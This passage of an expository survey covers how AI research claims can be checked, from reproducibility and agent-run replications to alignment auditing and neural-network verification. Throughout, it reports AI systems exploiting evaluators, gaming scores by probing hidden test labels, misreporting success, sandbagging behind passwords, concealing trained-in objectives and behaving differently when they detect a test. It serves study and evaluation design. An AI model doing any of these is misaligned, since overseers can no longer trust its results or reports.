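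The matrix result is easy to check. Each of the product's 16 entries must be the right combination of the 256 possible products of one entry from each matrix. A program expands the 48 multiplications and compares 16 × 256 = 4,096 coefficients with the correct values, which takes a laptop less than a second. It can use exact arithmetic, so the check gives a definite yes or no. The previous best general method for matrices of complex numbers comes from Volker Strassen's 1969 algorithm and takes 49 multiplications.

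A search like this also finds weaknesses in the evaluator. Terence Tao, who tried AlphaEvolve on dozens of mathematical problems, found it extremely good at this. In one problem, the goal was to find a polygon in which every corner has four other corners at the same distance from it. The first evaluator accepted distances that were equal up to a tiny rounding error, so AlphaEvolve put many of the corners in almost the same place, which made their distances from any other corner close enough to count as equal. Exact arithmetic prevents this, as does interval arithmetic, which tracks how large the rounding error could be.

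In 2025 Sakana AI announced that its AI system had made some GPU programs 10 to 100 times faster. The company later acknowledged that the system had exploited a flaw in the evaluation code, which in some cases let it skip the check that the faster program still gave correct answers. An evaluator that works for a few honest submissions may therefore be much too easy for an automated search to exploit.

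### Why identical code gives different numbers

Rerunning a neural network rarely allows an exact comparison of results, because computers round their arithmetic and the order of additions can affect the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds the result to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101. A GPU splits long sums among many processors, and the order of the additions can change from run to run or from one type of GPU to another.

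These rounding differences are usually tiny, but they can change which token a language model picks when two are almost equally likely. Because the model writes one token at a time, the rest of the answer then depends on that choice.

Companies that host models also process several users' requests in a batch, and the size of the batch can affect the order of the additions. Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab (2025) turned off one model's deliberate randomness, asked it the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens, New York and eight as New York City. When the researchers rewrote the software so that batch size no longer affected the order, all 1,000 answers were identical, but producing them took about 60% longer.

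A company can also change a hosted model without changing the model's name. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou found that GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51% between March and June 2023. Once a company retires an old version, outsiders can no longer rerun a study that used it.

A checker therefore needs a tolerance. CORE-Bench, which tests whether AI agents can rerun the code of published papers, sets its tolerance by running each paper's code three times. It accepts any answer within a 95% prediction interval, the range expected to contain the next result. With only three runs, this range extends about five standard deviations either side of the average. This test seldom rejects a correct rerun, but it can accept a wrong one when results vary a lot between runs.

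Retraining a model usually changes the result more than rerunning a trained one. If scores vary between training runs with a standard deviation of 1 point, the difference between one old run and one new run has a standard deviation of √(1² + 1²), or about 1.4 points. A tolerance that accepts 95% of honest repeats must be about 2.8 points either way. Many papers claim improvements smaller than that, so a repeat could pass without showing any improvement. To test an improvement, someone has to train both methods several times and compare the averages.

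### Three seeds or twenty

A random seed determines the starting values of a network and the order in which it sees the training examples. Suppose researchers train methods A and B with three seeds each, and A scores 1.2 points higher on average. If the standard deviation for each method is 1 point, the standard error of the difference is

√(1²/3 + 1²/3) ≈ 0.82 points.

The lead is only about one and a half times its standard error. The next table shows the result of a standard t-test, and what the result would be with twenty seeds each and the same lead.

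| Seeds per method | Standard error | 95% interval for A's lead | Chance of a gap this large if A and B were equally good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.82 | −1.1 to 3.5 | 22% |
| 20 | 0.32 | 0.6 to 1.8 | 0.05% |

With three seeds, A's lead could easily be noise, and B might even be better. With twenty, A is almost certainly better under these test conditions. If each training run took 10 hours on an H100, the three-seed comparison would cost $120 and the twenty-seed comparison $800. That is affordable for a small model, but nobody trains a frontier model forty times to measure how much its scores vary.

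The lead would probably shrink as the researchers added seeds, because authors are more likely to publish a comparison that happened to come out well. More seeds also can't correct an unfair comparison. If the authors tuned A for a week and used B's default settings, running twenty seeds would only measure the effect of the tuning more precisely.

The standard deviation on one test may also be a poor guide to the standard deviation on another. Thomas McCoy and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, 100 times with different seeds. On a standard test of whether one sentence implies another, every copy's accuracy was between 83.6% and 84.8%. But on pairs like "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the first sentence doesn't imply the second, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%. A conclusion about this ability based on a single copy would have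 depended heavily on the seed.

### Harnesses and scoring rules

The harness around a model can affect its score much more than the seed does. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with an adapter made for OpenAI's models on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which AI systems have to work out the rules of unfamiliar games without instructions. Buntz (2026) explains in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* that the adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one call to the next. OpenAI gives the higher score in its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, and says that the model "saturates" the test. Both scores are legitimate, but the lower one is better for comparing Astra with other companies' models, which were also tested with the standard harness.

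The choice of harness can even change which model scores higher. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested models on 39 CORE-Bench tasks. With a harness called CORE-Agent, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 100% and GPT-5.4 scored 51%. With OpenCode, Opus 4.6 scored 82% and GPT-5.4 scored 85%, a difference of one task. The reasoning settings also varied, so the harness may not explain the whole change, but a single leaderboard entry would not have shown the change at all.

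The scoring rules matter too, especially when a model cheats. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solving four honestly, failing three and cheating on three. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 57% (four of seven) if METR discards those attempts. The time horizon is therefore shorter than these tasks under the first rule and longer under the other two.

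METR calculated three different time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it treated the model's cheating. Discarding the cheating attempts gave 71 hours, according to R&D World, but it also removed the data for several of the longest tasks. The confidence interval for that estimate was 13 to 11,400 hours. METR said it considered none of its numbers for the model robust. Anyone with the logs could repeat all three calculations and still not know the model's true time horizon.

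### AI agents as checkers

AI agents can now do much of the work of rerunning published code. On CORE-Bench's hardest level, the agent gets a paper's code and data, installs the required software, runs the code and answers questions about the output. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports that GPT-4.1 succeeded on 33% of the 45 papers at a total cost of $107, and GPT-5 on 27% for $32. In June 2026, Nadgir and colleagues reported that the best agent could do every task in their corrected version of the benchmark.

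Better agents had exposed problems in the original benchmark, so it needed correcting. Fifteen tasks had errors, such as a wrong answer key, and twenty had shortcuts, such as a saved file that already contained the answer. An agent could have passed by copying the number from that file without rerunning anything.

Nadgir and colleagues also found that agents already save experts a lot of time when rerunning code. Five of the researchers tried to rerun results from 20 papers, in 25 sessions with an agent and 25 without. The sessions without an agent took 2.1 times as long, and the real difference was probably larger, because five of them hit the three-hour limit. In 19 of the sessions with an agent, the agent needed no help beyond being started.

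Agents do much worse when they have to train a model or write missing code. For each of 100 NeurIPS papers, Salunkhe and colleagues chose in advance one result to reproduce, a tolerance and a computing budget. One task, for example, was to classify satellite images with an accuracy of about 79.42%. The best success rate was 41% when the authors had released everything, 27% when the agent had to train the model, and 15% when it also had to write the code.

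Salunkhe and colleagues tested four fairly cheap models and left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of cost, so stronger agents might do better. Failed attempts used only 29% of their budget on average, so computing power was not the main obstacle. The most common mistake was to implement the method without comparing any part of it with the paper's numbers. The average cost was $12 per attempt and $66 per confirmed result. Without released code, only 13 of 132 attempts succeeded, or about $120 per success if those attempts also cost $12 on average.

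The strongest agent overall succeeded on 41%, 27% and 12% of the papers in these three groups. Weighted by how common each kind of paper is, those rates imply that the agent would confirm about 27% of the conference's papers. Agents like these can help good papers stand out, but it would be a mistake to reject papers yet because an agent failed to confirm them. If 90% of papers are right, and an agent confirms 41% of the right ones and 2% of the wrong ones, then a paper it confirms is 99.5% likely to be right, but one it fails to confirm is still 84% likely to be right.

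The agents' own reports of success are unreliable. The four agents claimed success 128 times, but a separate AI auditor that examined the logs and outputs confirmed only 73 successes. For one agent, it confirmed 10 of 43. The auditor agreed fairly well, but not perfectly, with human graders. In another 76 attempts, the agent ran the right experiment but missed the target. Nobody knows whether the agent, the paper or ordinary variation between runs caused these misses, because no person has repeated the experiments on the same machines.

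PaperBench is harder because agents have to rebuild the main experiments of 20 papers without seeing the original code. Its score is the weighted share of a long list of requirements that the agent meets, not the share of papers it replicates. *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (2026) reports an average score of 33.7% for its system, AiScientist, and a cost of about $832 to evaluate all 20 papers. *PAPERBENCHX* (2026) extends the idea to other sciences and scores the agent on evidence that a fresh run of its code reproduces.

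An exact match may not be the right goal. In *Replica*, a set of tasks introduced in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, 2026), an agent has one hour on a seventh of a GPU to recreate a figure from a paper. It often has to shrink the experiment, so its numbers should differ from the original's. Falck and colleagues call replication "inherently non-verifiable" and use an AI judge that considers, among other things, whether the experiment tests the paper's claim. According to this judge, their small agent, Faraday, beat Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73% of the machine learning tasks. But they had trained Faraday to score well with the same judge, so the comparison depends heavily on how well the judge agrees with human experts.

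The largest attempt so far took place in July and August 2026, when 1,221 people used coding agents to test papers from another major conference, ICML. Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that automated judging found at least one verified claim in 51% of the 2,226 papers examined, and at least one false or contested claim in 23%. For 242 papers, different teams got conflicting results. The project found real mistakes, including a paper whose code did not use the formula in its text, and several authors began corrections. Reviewers also found that some of the supposed refutations were wrong. Many participants got free GPU time, but Hugging Face (2026), which ran the project, warned that the main expense for some papers was access to private models or paid search.

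### Papers that rerun but answer nothing

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on questions where there was no number to match. The central questions of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions were how to control the personas that language models adopt, and how to detect when a model that works on tables is given data unlike its training data. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for its own use and additional money for GPUs to write a paper on each. The researchers who wrote the original submissions then reviewed the results.

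The agents did all the engineering. They searched the literature, repaired broken GPU environments, ran hundreds of experiments and supplied code to regenerate their results. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the harness, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. But the reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

In the second project, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal would. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this "a huge leap". In the first project, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents also asked AI reviewers for comments. When the AI reviewers pointed out serious problems, the agents added caveats instead of changing the research.

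The study is small. The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. But a further run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions failed in similar ways, and the reviewers' objections are specific enough for others to check. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had faked or hidden results, so a filter that only reran the code would probably have passed both papers.

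### Proofs about private models

Outsiders can't rerun a model that a company keeps secret, but cryptography partly solves this. The company publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes the model's weights (its learned numbers) without revealing them. For each test question, it then publishes the answer with a proof that the committed model produced it.

To make the proof, a program turns every step of the calculation into equations and combines them into polynomials that are equal only if all the steps are right. The verifier compares the polynomials at a random point. Two different polynomials of degree one million can agree at no more than a million points, so if the verifier chooses from 10⁷⁶ possible points, a false proof has at most one chance in 10⁷⁰ of passing this comparison. The verifier never sees the weights and does far less computation than running the model would take.

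Producing the proof is slow. Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang (2024) reported that their system, zkLLM, took just under 15 minutes to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion weights. The pass itself would normally take less than a second. At 15 minutes each, proofs for a test of 1,000 short questions would take 250 GPU-hours and cost about $500. That is a reasonable price for an important claim, but proofs for frontier models would cost more because those models are much larger.

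Proving how a company trained a model takes far more computation. Kaizen, a system from 2024, needed about 15 minutes to prove each training step of an image classifier with only 10 million weights. At that rate, proving 10,000 steps would take more than three months. For now, letting a trusted outsider run the private model usually takes much less computation.

A proof of this kind certifies only that the calculation was done correctly. The answer key may still be wrong, the model may have seen the questions during training, or the company may have tried 27 models and published the proof for the best one. Requiring the company to commit to one model before anyone draws the questions would prevent the last two problems.

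Some private claims cannot be checked by rerunning a calculation. Kirgis and colleagues mention OpenAI's statement that GPT-5.6 Sol saved its researchers several weeks by helping to train a smaller model. Even with full access to both models, an outsider would have to estimate how long the researchers would have taken without GPT-5.6 Sol.

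## Which alignment claims can be tested against a known answer?

Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Many claims about alignment cannot be checked against a known answer. For example, if an auditor examines a new model and reports that it has no hidden goal, nobody can look up whether that is true. Researchers therefore create cases where they know the answer. They train a flaw into a model and see whether an auditor finds it, build a network whose workings they know, or hide the correct labels from a method and measure how well it does without them.

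### Planted flaws

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic planted an objective in a language model and asked four teams to find it. Developers often train language models with a reward model, a program that scores their answers. The researchers taught the model that reward models have dozens of odd preferences, such as liking recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit these preferences and conceal that it was doing so. The three teams that could examine the model's weights and training data identified the objective. The fourth team could only talk to the model and did not identify it.

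Human teams can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) instead used an AI investigator, which retains nothing from earlier games. They made 56 versions of one open model, Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behaviour in some models with example conversations and in others with invented documents describing it. They then trained the models not to admit to the behaviour, using either a weaker or a stronger method.

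The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. It ended every investigation with ten guesses, and another AI model counted a success if any guess was right.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Many generated texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Many generated prompts that make the model write a user's messages | 53.2% |
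| Many generated openings for the model's own answers | 51.6% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

Steering did harm because the steered models often reported flaws they did not have, and the investigator followed these false leads. Other failures occurred when the investigator misread good evidence. Petri's summaries directly described one model growing more excitable as a conversation went on, but the investigator mistook this for flattery.

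The scoring is generous because wrong guesses aren't penalized, so an investigator can raise its score by making its ten guesses as varied as possible. Every model also had a flaw, so the success rates don't show how often the investigator would wrongly report one in a harmless model.

The researchers also tuned their tools on 12 of the 56 models, including one from their main example of a tool that reads a model's internal activity. In that example, a sparse autoencoder, which separates the activity into features that people can label, raised the investigator's success from 1 run in 16 to 8 on a model that was sceptical of AI regulation. A model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers is a better example because it was not among the 12. Ordinary chat rarely exposed this behaviour. When a tool made the model write users' messages, the model invented users who said they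 worked at Anthropic, and the investigator found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs.

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, did test for false accusations of sandbagging, which means concealing an ability during a test. One team at the UK AI Security Institute trained two models to do badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. It also prepared three harmless models, some with distracting habits such as using too many double negatives. A second team had 160 person-hours to identify the sandbaggers. It judged one of the five models correctly, accusing all three harmless models and missing one sandbagger. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, it got two right, compared with an average of 2.5 from tossing a coin for each model.

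Training gave the most useful result. Training on a single correct example from a test restored both sandbaggers' full performance on that test. But the same training sometimes raised the scores of harmless models, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. A developer could still use the training to measure what a model can do, even without knowing whether it had been sandbagging.

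### The same flaw, planted differently

How easily an auditor finds a flaw depends heavily on how the researchers planted it. In *AuditBench*, average success was 51.3% on models trained with documents and the weaker concealment method, but 22.2% on models trained with conversations and the stronger method. Tools that read or alter a model's internal activity helped on the first group but made results slightly worse on both groups with stronger concealment.

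Some of this could be because certain training methods produce a stronger flaw. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) controlled for that by planting the same quirk, such as a preference for Italian food, in seven ways and adjusting the training until the models showed it about equally often. The study then used an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity. The oracle identified the quirk 41.1% of the time on average in models that had learned it directly, but only 16.3% of the time in models that had learned it by imitating one of those, and 10.8% in models that had learned it as part of a more realistic training process.

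The models were small and their quirks harmless, so the percentages may not apply to a frontier model that deceives people. Still, the results show that a tool's score on one kind of planted flaw can be very misleading. Szablewski and colleagues sensibly recommend testing each tool on models trained in many different ways.

### Networks with a known mechanism

A claim about how a network reaches its answers needs a different kind of answer key. Tracr, which David Lindner and colleagues at Google DeepMind released in 2023, turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind language models. If the program counts how often each letter occurs in a word, researchers know which part of the network does the counting. They can check whether an interpretability tool, which tries to explain a network's inner workings, identifies that part. But these networks are much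 tidier than trained ones, so a tool that works on them may fail on an ordinary model.

A more realistic alternative is to train an ordinary language model to follow a known rule. In a set of models called Pando, the rule might be for deciding whether to buy a car based on its features. The researchers know the rule but not how the network computes it. An AI agent looks at some of the model's decisions and a tool's output, works out what the rule might be, and predicts the model's decisions on new cases. A program scores the predictions.

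*How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) tested nine tools on 80 of these models. The original training had damaged the models' general abilities, and some answered only "yes" or "no" when asked to explain themselves. When the researchers planted the same rules by a gentler method, the models recovered much of their lost ability. The logit lens, a tool that shows which words rank highest partway through a network's calculation, improved most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most. So clumsy training can make a planted rule either easier or harder to find, and an auditor can't correct for it just by assuming that real flaws will be harder to find than planted ones.

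### From planted flaws to natural ones

The best argument for planted flaws is that they let researchers count how many an auditor misses. When an auditor finds three natural flaws in a model, nobody knows how many others remain. Planted flaws can also be harder to find than natural ones. Taylor and colleagues point out that their sandbagging models had learned to underperform without needing to reason about it in writing, where an auditor might have read it.

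The best evidence on the other side comes from *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), which presents a way to get known answers about natural behaviour. The researchers look for something odd that a model does, change the prompt and see whether the behaviour stops. For example, in 26 of 30 attempts, Google's Gemma 3 27B answered that a short function, randomNum(10, 2), returned numbers from 2 to 9. The function actually returns 2 to 11. When the researchers renamed its inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake once in 30 attempts, so the names had evidently caused it.

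An AI predictor then read each conversation and judged whether a particular change to the prompt would change the behaviour. The researchers gave it three kinds of tool that had helped auditors find planted flaws, including activation oracles and sparse autoencoders. None of them improved its predictions. Changing the predictor or letting another AI system tune the tools overnight didn't help either.

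Karvonen and colleagues have a plausible explanation. A planted quirk often shows up in a model's internal activity as a concept unrelated to the conversation, such as a secret word nobody has mentioned, whereas the cause of a natural behaviour is usually already in the prompt. The tools tended to detect both the cause and the behaviour without connecting them. One tool describes internal activity in ordinary language, and its descriptions included the connection for only 0.6% of the changes that mattered.

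This is strong evidence that success in auditing games does not carry over to explaining everyday mistakes. It is weaker evidence about hidden goals, because the experiment changed the task as well as the type of flaw. The predictor was given the behaviour and had to judge its cause, whereas an auditor has to discover the behaviour. A hidden goal that arose by accident might still leave an out-of-place concept that a tool could find.

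For now, researchers have good reason to distrust a tool that fails to find planted flaws, and a tool that finds them is worth testing further, preferably on flaws planted in several other ways and on natural behaviour that researchers can switch on and off.

### Hidden labels and a weak teacher

People may eventually have to supervise AI systems that understand a task better than they do. In 2023 Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI proposed studying this with two models. A weak model labels some training data, making mistakes, and a stronger model learns from those labels. The researchers know the correct labels but use them only to calculate the score, called the performance gap recovered (PGR):

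PGR = (result − weak) / (ceiling − weak).

Here "weak" is the weak model's accuracy, "result" is the strong model's accuracy after learning from the weak model's labels, and "ceiling" is the strong model's accuracy after learning from correct labels. If these are 60%, 81% and 90%, the PGR is (81 − 60) / (90 − 60) = 0.7, which means the strong model has recovered 70% of the gap between the weak model's accuracy and the ceiling. The score becomes unreliable when this gap is small. If the weak model scored 88% and the ceiling were 90%, raising the result by one percentage point would raise the PGR by 0.5.

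Because a program can calculate the PGR, AI agents can work on the problem without a person judging each attempt. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents. The models being trained had to learn which of two chatbot answers people preferred. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, after 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000.

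The agents could submit as many answers as they liked, and they found several ways to raise the score without solving the problem:

- They trained models with many random seeds, kept the luckiest one and used it to train the next.
- They changed their answer to a single test question, left the rest alone and watched whether the score rose, which revealed the correct label.
- In mathematics, they noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right.
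- In programming, they ran the code to see whether it worked, so they needed neither the weak teacher nor the strong student.

None of the researchers had predicted these tricks. Limiting submissions stopped the tricks only at a very strict limit of about ten in hundreds of hours. The researchers had also set aside harder mathematics and programming questions to expose shortcuts, but some worked on those questions too.

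Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the agents in effect used the test set for tuning, so the 0.97 is probably too high. On new tasks, which are a fairer test, the best method also worked for both mathematics and programming, while another worked for mathematics but not programming. When the researchers tried a third promising method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, the gain was half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect they had not drawn out enough of what the larger model knew. So the agents found methods that work, but Anthropic has not yet shown that any of them helps a model people use.

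### Ten failures that already have benchmarks

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) applied a similar approach to ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's safety training). For each behaviour, five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked in parallel, inventing ways to retrain a small open model. Each method got about 30 minutes on one GPU.

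The score used the same idea as PGR. For each of three to five benchmarks, a program calculated the fraction of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score that the new method closed. It combined these fractions with a geometric mean, which multiplies n numbers and takes the nth root. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would have an ordinary average of 53% but a geometric mean of zero, so the agents had to improve the model's score on every benchmark. The program also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions.

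For all ten failures, the top-ranked method beat the untrained model on a benchmark never disclosed to the agents. The selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large and reduced bad behaviour in nearly all of Petri's test conversations. When agents worked with only one benchmark, their gains did not generalize, which is good evidence that using several matters.

A monitoring system found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a better score, which one agent called "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Others imitated the benchmarks in their training data or tried to mislead the AI reviewer that approved their code. Only resubmission got a method into the top three. The 2.4% rate includes only the cheating that the monitor caught, and an agent that tried harder to avoid detection might have got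 away with more.

Chen and colleagues also gave 28 experienced researchers up to eight hours each to propose ideas on seven of the ten failures. The agents searched for an average of 6.4 hours, and their best method beat the best human idea on all seven. Chen and colleagues say this is not a direct comparison, because the human researchers could not test and revise their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 noisy scores, which makes it look better than it was. Some frontier-lab researchers might have produced stronger ideas.

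The comparison is therefore better evidence about feedback than about talent. A fairer comparison would let people see their scores and try again. The existing one also provides little evidence about price. Each agent cost about $4 an hour and each person $150, but five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost $960, not counting the GPUs, while one person working for eight hours would cost $1,200.

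In a separate experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 retrained an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, its best attempt scored 65% on a Petri audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This is impressive for about 2,400 training examples, but Sonnet 5 had been optimizing that same audit score and made more than 50 attempts.

All of these results depend on someone having already identified the failure and built a good test for it. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much alignment research lacks such a test, so automated researchers could make systematic mistakes that neither they nor humans notice.

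### Models that recognize a test

A behavioural benchmark can also mislead if the model can detect that it is being tested. Suppose a model deceives users in 10% of real conversations but never when it detects a test. If it detects 80% of tests, the benchmark will show a deception rate of only 2%. Tests with hidden labels are less vulnerable to this problem because detecting the test does not reveal the answers.

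Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, reported that it had grown during an experimental training run, with mentions of being tested in the model's written reasoning rising from a rate of 2% to 20.6%. When they trained models not to act covertly against people's instructions, covert behaviour fell, but the models became more aware of their situation. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) points out that some of the apparent improvement may therefore have come from recognising the tests. This possibility is serious because adding or removing thoughts about being tested in a model's reasoning changed how often it acted covertly.

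Newer models are good at telling tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) gave twelve models transcripts of both kinds and asked how likely each transcript was to be a test. The four open models would rank a random test above a random real conversation about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On some benchmarks, three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google gave an average probability of a test above 83%. These figures measure whether models can recognize a test when asked, and a model working on a task may not consider the question.

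Developers usually measure a model's evaluation awareness by searching its written reasoning for mentions of a test. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies linking such mentions to more refusals and inflated safety scores. But the effect seems to vary between models, so an evaluator can't apply one standard correction to every model's score. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a study in which adding or removing the mentions had little or no effect on the answers of open models. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

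In their experiments on larger models, Chen and colleagues sensibly rejected any training method that made a model more aware of tests. This precaution works only for awareness they can measure, and a model may recognize a test without writing that down.

Planted behaviour can also help detect when a model recognizes a test without saying so. Hua and colleagues (2025) trained a model to add type hints, which are optional notes about the kind of data a program uses, when it believed it was being tested. The hints are harmless and easy to detect automatically. Researchers have since used this kind of model to look for cases where the hints appear but the written reasoning never mentions a test. Ordinary models have no such marker, so nobody knows how often they recognize a test without mentioning it.

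## What can be proved about a trained AI model?

A trained neural network is a fixed mathematical function, so in principle people can prove theorems about it. A proof can cover every input in a stated range, while a test covers only the inputs somebody tries. A model that detects a test may also behave differently afterwards. So far, people can prove modest claims about fairly large networks and more ambitious claims about tiny ones.

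### Small changes that cannot alter the answer

Suppose a network correctly identifies a stop sign in a photo. A robustness certificate establishes that the network gives the same answer for every version of the photo in which no pixel differs by more than a stated amount. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives the general form of the problem. For a network Φ, a set X of inputs and a set S of unacceptable outputs, the task is to show that

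Φ(x) is not in S, for every x in X.

Nobody could run the network on every input in X. A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers. If each number can go up one step, go down one step or stay the same, there are 3^3072 possible images, a number with more than 1,400 digits.

The simplest alternative, interval bound propagation, calculates the range of values that each neuron can take. Consider a network with one input x and two neurons, a and b, which replace any negative result with zero:

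a = max(0, 2x)
b = max(0, x + 1)
output y = a − b

The answer is "yes" if y is positive. When x is 2, a is 4 and b is 3, so y is 1 and the answer is "yes". The table shows what happens when x can vary.

| | x changes by up to 0.25 | x changes by up to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Range of x | 1.75 to 2.25 | 1.5 to 2.5 |
| Range of a | 3.5 to 4.5 | 3 to 5 |
| Range of b | 2.75 to 3.25 | 2.5 to 3.5 |
| Computed range of y | 0.25 to 1.75 | −0.5 to 2.5 |
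| True range of y | 0.75 to 1.25 | 0.5 to 1.5 |

For changes of up to 0.25, the computed range is entirely positive, which proves that the answer stays "yes". For changes of up to 0.5, the answer still never changes, but the method fails to prove it. This is because the method subtracts the largest b from the smallest a, and these occur at different values of x (2.5 for b and 1.5 for a).

The computed range of y is three times as wide as the true one, and such errors multiply with depth. If a deeper network repeated this pattern ten times, adding 1 each time to undo the subtraction, its output would vary no more than its input. But for a tiny change in x, the computed range would be 3^10, or about 59,000, times as wide as the true one.

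Better methods keep track of how the neurons' values depend on the same inputs. One of them uses zonotopes, which *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) defines as a centre plus movements of limited size in fixed directions. Here x is 2 + 0.5e, where e is between −1 and 1. Then a is 4 + e, b is 3 + 0.5e, and y is 1 + 0.5e, so the method gives y's exact range, 0.5 to 1.5.

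This works perfectly only because neither neuron's sum changes sign. When a sum can be positive or negative, the verifier has to approximate or check the two cases separately, and twenty such neurons can produce about a million combinations. The general problem is NP-hard, so verifiers for large networks usually use methods that sometimes fail to prove a true claim.

### How large the networks can be

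Every year, researchers compare their verifiers in a competition called VNN-COMP. Eight teams took part in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*), and the number rose to eleven in July 2026. The next table gives some results for the 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

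| Networks | Parameters | Claims proved | Claims refuted | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision advice for aircraft | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Small-image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGGNet16, an image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The transformers were harder to verify than VGGNet16, the largest network, because every transformer task allowed changes to the whole image, while some VGGNet16 tasks allowed only one pixel to change. The transformers also contain more complicated operations, and the designers had removed the tasks that a simple method could solve. These transformers have only two or three layers and classify about 60% of ordinary images correctly, so they are much smaller and less capable than a modern language model.

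Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer tasks. Those results may be correct, but the designers had removed most of the tasks with known counterexamples, so a tool that wrongly answered "proved" every time would probably have gone unnoticed.

The competition's organizers can check a claimed counterexample by running the network on it, but they usually have to trust the verifier when it reports that none exists. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, received 94 penalties for wrong results or missing counterexamples. Vibecheck, which Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak created in two months with Claude Code, came second and received none. The organizers eventually want to require proofs that a separate program can check, which would make a verifier's track record much less important.

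Networks that are easy to verify also tend to be less accurate. Ordinary classifiers get well over 90% of the images in CIFAR-10, a standard test, right. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organizers, contributed six classifiers trained to be easier to verify. One of them classifies 83.5% of the images correctly. For 66.0% of all the images, α,β-CROWN could prove that the answer was right and that no change of up to 2/255 of the brightness scale would alter it. A similar network classifies 57.2% correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove the same for 35.5% with changes of up to 8/255.

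A claim such as "66% certified accuracy" is easy to filter because anyone with the weights can run a verifier, but the run can take a long time. On the first network, the verifier reached its 1,000-second limit on 658 of 10,000 images, using about 183 hours of computing without an answer for those images.

The claim is also narrow. A certificate for one photo of a stop sign does not cover a second photo. It does not cover the same sign with a sticker on it either, because a sticker changes a few pixels by a large amount.

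### Proofs that grade an explanation

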